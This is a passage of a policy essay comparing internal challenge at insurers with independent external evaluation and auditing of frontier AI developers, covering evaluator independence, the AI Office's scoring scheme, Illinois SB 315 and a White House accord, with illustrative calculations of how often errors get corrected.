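The checklist comes from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published in December 2025. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Code sets no fixed period for past interests and leaves the matter to "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies. An insurer's internal auditors face a stricter written rule on this point than the Code's evaluators.

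Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but the evidence doesn't go that far. The examples show relationships that a careful reader would want to know about, not that any of these people changed a finding. METR's reports on Anthropic have been critical enough to be evidence against capture. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company or taken money from its staff might leave too few people able to run the tests. A recusal period of a year or two, with full disclosure after that, would exclude fewer of them.

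### The AI Office's scoring scheme

The AI Office may soon settle some of these questions. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published a report on the workshop on 21 October. The European Commission wants evaluators to be free from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". "Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence" and could cover talks about a job or a large donation.

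Participants generally welcomed the proposal, but they raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office selected them partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some probably work for organisations that the scheme would score. Their advice is still useful, because few other people know how the work is done. The AI Office says that these are its current views and that they may change.

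A score would help the AI Office judge the Signatory's explanation of its choice of evaluators, which each Model Report must include. It could also put pressure on a Signatory that picks a poorly rated evaluator. But if six evaluators all pass, the Signatory can still hire the one with the mildest tests, and the evaluators will know this.

The scheme covers evaluators that developers engage, but not the independent experts that the Commission may appoint. The Commission's draft criteria for those experts covered shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as recent contracts. The Future of Life Institute (2026) considered these criteria relevant but too narrow and too weak.

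The AI Office is still collecting ideas on embedded evaluators. The European Commission has listed cooling-off periods, the rotation of individual evaluators and the question of who should grade evaluators as possible topics for January's workshop. Rotation would limit the gradual seduction that Moore and his colleagues describe, but evaluators would lose some of the inside knowledge that embedding is meant to give them. Rotating individuals while keeping the same organisation may be the better compromise.

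### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have published terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets five conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
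- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence. Companies may redact only for reasons such as privacy, security and trade secrets, and within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue after such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for customers' data.

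More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and more than 200 have now signed, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories include academics with no obvious stake, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, does have a stake, because its members would do much of the work.

The funding condition deals with the €480,000 loss in the example, which a ban on result-dependent fees would not affect. However, the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money, and it leaves companies to choose their evaluators.

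Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop one AI company from controlling another's evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. The Code's definition has the same weakness, because it covers only dependence on the Signatory and its subsidiaries and associates. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's investment is more likely to make an evaluator harsh than lenient, so it wouldn't add to a firm's optimism, but it would give the firm an easy excuse to dismiss a bad result.

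Even fully independent evaluators can achieve little if the rules define their task too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.

### What the Code lacks

The Code contains none of the three Gujarat reforms, and the Forum's letter contains only a partial version of one:

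| Reform in Gujarat | The Code | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No; the Signatory appoints its evaluators | No; companies choose, but should take in several |
| Central payment | No; the Signatory may pay evaluators directly | Partly; funding should survive an unflattering report |
| Back-checks | No duty; a repeat by a third party is one optional way to show that a test is reproducible | No; evaluators may report disagreements |

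The AI Office's scheme could make random assignment possible, because evaluators could be drawn from its list of approved organisations. For some risks the list would be short. Perhaps only three organisations could run a serious test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one of them might be busy. Drawing between the other two would still prevent the company from choosing the more lenient one.

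Paying evaluators centrally would require a fund that collects a fee from each developer and is managed by someone other than the developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model for trusted outside institutions. But TÜV's customers normally pay for their own inspections, so copying TÜV would not by itself stop developers from paying their own evaluators.

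The Commission can already appoint experts to test a model, so back-checks look easiest to introduce. However, random checks of one in five evaluations would not fit comfortably under either of its two legal grounds for appointing those experts. In Gujarat, auditors knew that any visit might be among the 20% chosen for a back-check, and evaluators under the Code would need to expect that any evaluation might be checked too.

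## Which arrangement better corrects optimism: the arguments compared

The case for having outsiders test a firm's assessment rests on four claims:

1. People inside the firm share its incentives and beliefs.
2. Outsiders don't.
3. Outsiders see enough to find the error.
4. Their findings change what the firm decides.

All four conditions have to hold. An evaluator with nothing at stake can't find an error in a document they never receive, and finding an error achieves little if the firm goes ahead anyway.

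Supporters of internal challenge can answer that insiders know more about the business, see the whole assessment, can object earlier and can make themselves heard all year. These claims don't depend on one another, so the case can still hold if one of them is weak. But they all concern what insiders are able to do, and an insider who is able to object may have reasons not to, as the motor insurer's head of risk did with the 3% inflation assumption.

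### Incentives and beliefs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why AI developers' own assessments fall short. One is groupthink, where members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. The other is commercial pressure on safety staff to narrow their work or approve a model early. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more outside auditing. Even so, the paper's description fits Kahneman's curriculum team well.

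A firm's employees don't all think alike, though. An actuary answers to a profession as well as an employer, and a risk officer may take the blame if the capital runs out. Anthropic's private risk report contained the estimate of just below two that made its public wording look too reassuring. So a safer, narrower claim about insiders is that most firms have doubters, but people who benefit from a low estimate often decide whose view goes into the report.

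Outsiders can also come to depend on the firm for income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators could easily become just as dependent on a few clients.

Some evaluators have avoided depending on AI developers. Someone at Redwood Research writes, in the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that losing the organisation's official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. However, an organisation that can manage without the developers' cooperation may also see less of their records.

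### What each side can see

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. Developers have an interest in this view, but the evidence on access supports it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have.

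Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend on how much an auditor can examine:

| Level | Typical work | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks on one system, with some internal documents | Some honest errors |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with interviews, internal records and repeats of some company tests | More errors, including some in company practices |
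| 3. High | Several years, with full access to all models | Subtle errors, and some deliberate deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous verification of systems, hardware and management | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

They place METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report at the lowest level, and in January they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. This is less of a problem for correcting optimism, because someone who sincerely believes a favourable figure has no reason to falsify the records behind it, so an auditor who cannot detect fraud may still find the mistake.

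Outsiders also know things that insiders don't. An evaluator who works with several developers can see that one of them allows far fewer attempts per task than the others.

Insiders have a clearer advantage in seeing the whole assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. For example, an evaluator may confirm that a public model is well protected while employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Insiders can make this mistake too, as the motor insurer's actuaries did when they confirmed the provisions without mentioning the 3%. But the head of risk had a right to see both figures, while an outside evaluator has to know what to ask for.

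### When a finding changes the decision

Outside tests have sometimes led developers to fix safety problems before release. Brundage and colleagues report such cases from government testing in Britain and the United States. But fixing a safeguard costs much less than delaying a flagship model, so these cases don't show that a developer would accept a finding that threatened the launch. The Code gives evaluators no vote on the release.

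Insiders can intervene while the plan is still easy to change. If an actuary objects to the 3% while managers are drafting the business plan, the managers only have to change a spreadsheet. After the board has approved the plan, acting on the same objection means paying a smaller dividend. However, an actuary who advises early may later have to review their own advice, so the adviser and the reviewer should ideally be different people.

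An internal critic can also lose influence by being heard all year. Colleagues get used to a risk officer who objects every month, whereas a board may set aside an afternoon for an outsider's report. But the risk officer can return to the subject at the next meeting, while an outside evaluator under the Code may have finished work before the Signatory decides how to respond.

### An illustrative calculation

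These strengths and weaknesses can be combined in a simple formula. All the numbers here are invented.

chance of correction = chance of finding the error × chance of reporting it × chance that the firm acts

| | Finds | Reports | Firm acts | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| External evaluation | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Internal challenge with low candour | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

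Internal challenge corrects about twice as many errors as external evaluation in this example, although outsiders are much more likely to report what they find. External evaluation corrects more if the chance that insiders speak up falls below about 0.35. The ranking therefore depends on insiders' candour, which differs between firms and is hard for a supervisor to observe.

On these figures, more independence would improve external evaluation only slightly. Increasing its reporting figure from 0.95 to 1 would leave the result at about 0.17, while better access that increased the chance of finding an error to 0.6 would raise the result to 0.29. But 0.95 may be too high for an evaluator that hopes for another contract, in which case independence would matter more.

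If the two checks work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.45

This estimate is probably too high, because the two groups often use the same data and assumptions. Suppose that 40 of every 100 errors lie in material that both groups trust, so neither finds them. Insiders find all of the other 60 and outsiders find 35 of them, so each group still finds as many errors as before. Internal challenge still corrects 34 errors, but external evaluation now adds only 7 instead of 11, for a total of 41. The total would fall further if firms that ignore their own risk officers also tend to ignore outsiders.

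Each check can also affect the other. If insiders look less carefully because they expect outsiders to catch any mistakes, their chance of finding an error might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The combined result would then be 0.35, hardly better than internal challenge alone. But an employee who knows that an outsider will read the file also has more reason to speak up first. If candour rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the combined result would be 0.51. An outside check may therefore help more by changing how insiders behave than by finding errors itself.

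### The supervisor and the loss record

A defender of Solvency II could object that insurers already have an outside check. Their supervisor reads every ORSA, earns nothing from a favourable one and can order changes, a power no AI evaluator has. So the fair comparison is between internal challenge plus a supervisor and external evaluation plus the AI Office.

That is right, but supervisors mostly read what the insurer has written, so they are better at making a firm act than at finding errors. If a supervisor found 15% of errors, always raised them and got the insurer to act nine times out of ten, it would correct 13.5% of errors on its own, or 43% together with internal challenge. Adding an independent outside review would raise this to 52%. The supervisor's involvement reduces the benefit of the outside review only slightly, from 11 percentage points to just under 10.

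Insurers also have a long record of losses, which AI developers mostly lack. A motor insurer's actuary who doubts the 3% can point to several years of claims, and a manager who disagrees has to explain why next year will be different. An AI safety researcher who doubts that a model is safe has no comparable record of past catastrophes, so the argument is more likely to be decided by seniority and confidence, which favours whoever wants to launch.

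This makes internal challenge weaker at AI developers, but it doesn't automatically make outsiders better, because they lack such a record too. Outsiders can run a second test, but that is more useful for measuring what a model can do than for estimating how much harm would follow.

The contrast is one of degree. HIH had claims data and still set aside too little, and the insurer in the flood-prone valley has no severe flood in its records. AI developers are also accumulating incidents and near misses, and a shared record of these would give internal doubters more evidence. For now, the calculation's figures for internal challenge seem more plausible for an insurer's ordinary claims than for an AI developer's rarest and worst risks.

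### Who is better placed at each point

A favourable judgement can enter an assessment at any of six points, and neither group is better placed at all of them.

| Point of entry | Internal challenge | Outside evaluation | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Insiders know the business but may have chosen the scenarios | Specialists know what real floods or attackers can do, but the firm may not ask | Outsiders, if asked |
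| Measurement | Actuaries know the gaps in their claims data | A separate test can expose a weak one | Insiders for claims, outsiders for AI models |
| Assumptions | Insiders can notice that two documents use different figures | Outsiders can compare several firms | Neither |
| Weighing of evidence | Colleagues and managers may want a particular answer | Outsiders have less invested in the result | Outsiders |
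| Threshold for "acceptable" | Internal auditors can read dated drafts and messages | Evaluators may see only the final threshold | Insiders |
| Disclosure | Insiders have both the public and the private version | Outsiders need access to the private version, but may be free to publish | Outsiders with access |

The Code uses outsiders for measurement, where they have a clear advantage with AI models. It does not require firms to involve them in choosing scenarios or weighing the evidence, where they might help just as much. Solvency II relies on insiders at all six points.

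### An outside review of the ORSA every few years

One way to combine the two checks would be to have an outside actuary examine each insurer's ORSA every three years. The actuary could re-estimate just the two or three assumptions that most affect the solvency ratio, working from the insurer's records, and report to the board and the supervisor. At the motor insurer they would start with claims inflation.

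If such a review cost €60,000, the motor insurer would pay €20,000 a year on average, less than 0.02% of its annual claims. For a captive insurer with €2 million of premiums, the same amount would be 1% of premiums, which is much harder to justify. A supervisor could exempt small companies, or require the review only from insurers whose earlier projections had repeatedly been too high.

The benefit would be modest too. In the illustrative calculation, an outside review adds at most 11 percentage points in the year it takes place, or less than 4 a year on average. But optimistic assumptions often carry over from one plan to the next, and if one lasted three years, an outsider would review it at least once.

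EIOPA, which rejected a separate review in 2012 and is now shortening its guidelines, would probably see this as a new burden. Insurers could add that most of them will soon pay for an audit of their solvency balance sheet. Asking the same auditor to test a few ORSA assumptions would cost less than hiring someone new.

A better objection is that the ORSA is supposed to be the insurer's own view. If a few consulting firms reviewed most ORSAs, insurers might adopt whatever assumptions those firms preferred, and any error in those assumptions would affect them all at the same time. Directors might also stop asking questions once an expert had approved the figures, as HIH's board could. A reviewer who listed the weakest assumptions without giving overall approval would leave more of the questioning to the directors.

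### Stronger internal audit at AI developers

AI developers could in turn copy insurers by keeping a permanent internal audit team, which the Code does not require Signatories to have. The team could check when the company set its threshold of 40 solved hacking tasks, compare its public statements with its private estimates, and test whether engineers had fixed the weaknesses that external evaluators reported.

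Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own. That is fair as far as the public is concerned, because outsiders can't know what the auditors left out. But an internal auditor can correct an error without convincing outsiders, by persuading the company to repeat a weak test before launch.

The salaries would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Finding the right people would be harder, since they need to understand the models and be willing to annoy colleagues. Many would also own shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead outside auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company, and a developer could apply the same rule to its head of internal audit. It could also allow only a board committee to dismiss that person.

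Even these protections may fail if staff believe that candour will damage their careers, a fear that OpenAI's dismissed researchers say the company has encouraged. The third row of the calculation, where candour is 0.3, represents an audit team in that position. Restoring candour to 0.7 would more than double the number of errors the team corrects, but a company can't do that by reorganising.

### Illinois and the audit of the whole process

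From 2028, Illinois will require outsiders to audit the process itself every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes a model has systemic-risk capabilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that no other state requires an independent annual audit.

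Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on that framework and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Ellul and Yerramilli measured something close to this authority at American banks. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes.

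The lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such a signature improves results. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

How much optimism this would catch depends on what the developer has promised. In the earlier example, the company's model solved 20 hacking tasks with one attempt each and 45 with ten. If the company's framework specifies one attempt and a threshold of 40, an auditor could find that the company followed its own rules. If the framework promises the strongest available testing methods, the auditor can object to allowing only one attempt per task. The auditor could also notice if the company had raised its threshold to 50 without announcing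 it, because the company must publish any material change to the framework with a justification.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but similarly calls the audit relatively modest, because the auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. Vague frameworks are a particular problem, since an auditor can't check compliance with a statement that the company "may" consult experts.

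One provision of the Act might reach further. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it is in the same section that the auditor has to check. An auditor could therefore arguably ask whether a published rating of "low" misleads readers. But the ban has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and that exception would protect many sincere optimists.

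### What the critics of SB 315 say

Industry groups opposed the audit rule, although Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The trade association CCIA (2026) objected that there are no recognised certification standards, licences or oversight arrangements for AI auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that State Senator John Curran saw nothing in an earlier version of the bill to stop a next-door neighbour from doing the audit. Legislators then tightened the rules on who qualifies as an auditor, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

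The NYU Stern Center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage new expertise. That seems likely, but the first audits may still be poor because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI safety.

Cost is the other main complaint. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, argues that compliance takes money companies could spend on advancing their models or on safety research. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4% of it. Good people are scarcer than money, because good auditors come from the same small group as good safety researchers. A first refusal to be audited would cost less in fines than the audit, since the maximum is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum for each later violation is $3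 million.

TechNet, a third industry group, worried that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Legislators can reduce that problem by giving auditors narrow questions with clear answers. One commenter cited by NTIA wanted AI audits to stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. But the answers to such questions rarely reveal optimism. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test its framework describes, but there is usually no clear answer to whether the test was demanding enough.

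It is also uncertain how far a good process leads to a good assessment. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method for examining both how organisations build AI systems and how well the systems work. They tried it on two systems, neither a frontier model, and found specific problems. They did not try to show that better processes cause better results, which they say would take long studies across many fields.

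### The White House Accord's auditors

A voluntary American agreement may put outside auditors into AI companies sooner. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
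2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports.

This is close to an insurer's arrangement, with an external auditor added. In principle it has the benefits of both checks, because the internal team can work all year and the auditor can tell the board what the team missed.

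The timetable is tight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

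The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they need are ready. They could usefully spend that time pointing out weak drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be reviewing their own work.

The Accord is also the easiest of the three arrangements to abandon:

| | The Code | SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | The model, one risk at a time | Compliance with the framework rules, and internal controls | Whether the controls work |
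| Timing | Before release, with two exceptions, and again afterwards | Every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026; no date for results |
| Who receives the findings | The AI Office | The state, and the public in redacted form | The board committee |
| If the company doesn't comply | It can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance with the AI Act | Fines | No legal penalty |

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that projects optimism in public may find it awkward to publish an auditor's doubts, and the board committee that receives those doubts owes its duties to the shareholders.

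The Code and SB 315 complement each other better than either complements the Accord. An evaluator under the Code can find the score of 45 but doesn't have to ask why the threshold is 40, while an auditor in Illinois can ask whether the company followed its own rules on thresholds but doesn't have to run any tests. A large developer that operates in both the EU and Illinois will face both checks from 2028, and would benefit from letting the evaluators and auditors see each other's reports.

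All these schemes will compete for the same few experts. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office and EU governments to pay for more capacity through grants and competitions. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for company accounts after Enron. It could strike off auditors who do careless work. But if it struck off even two of the few organisations able to test for biological risks, developers might have nobody left to hire.
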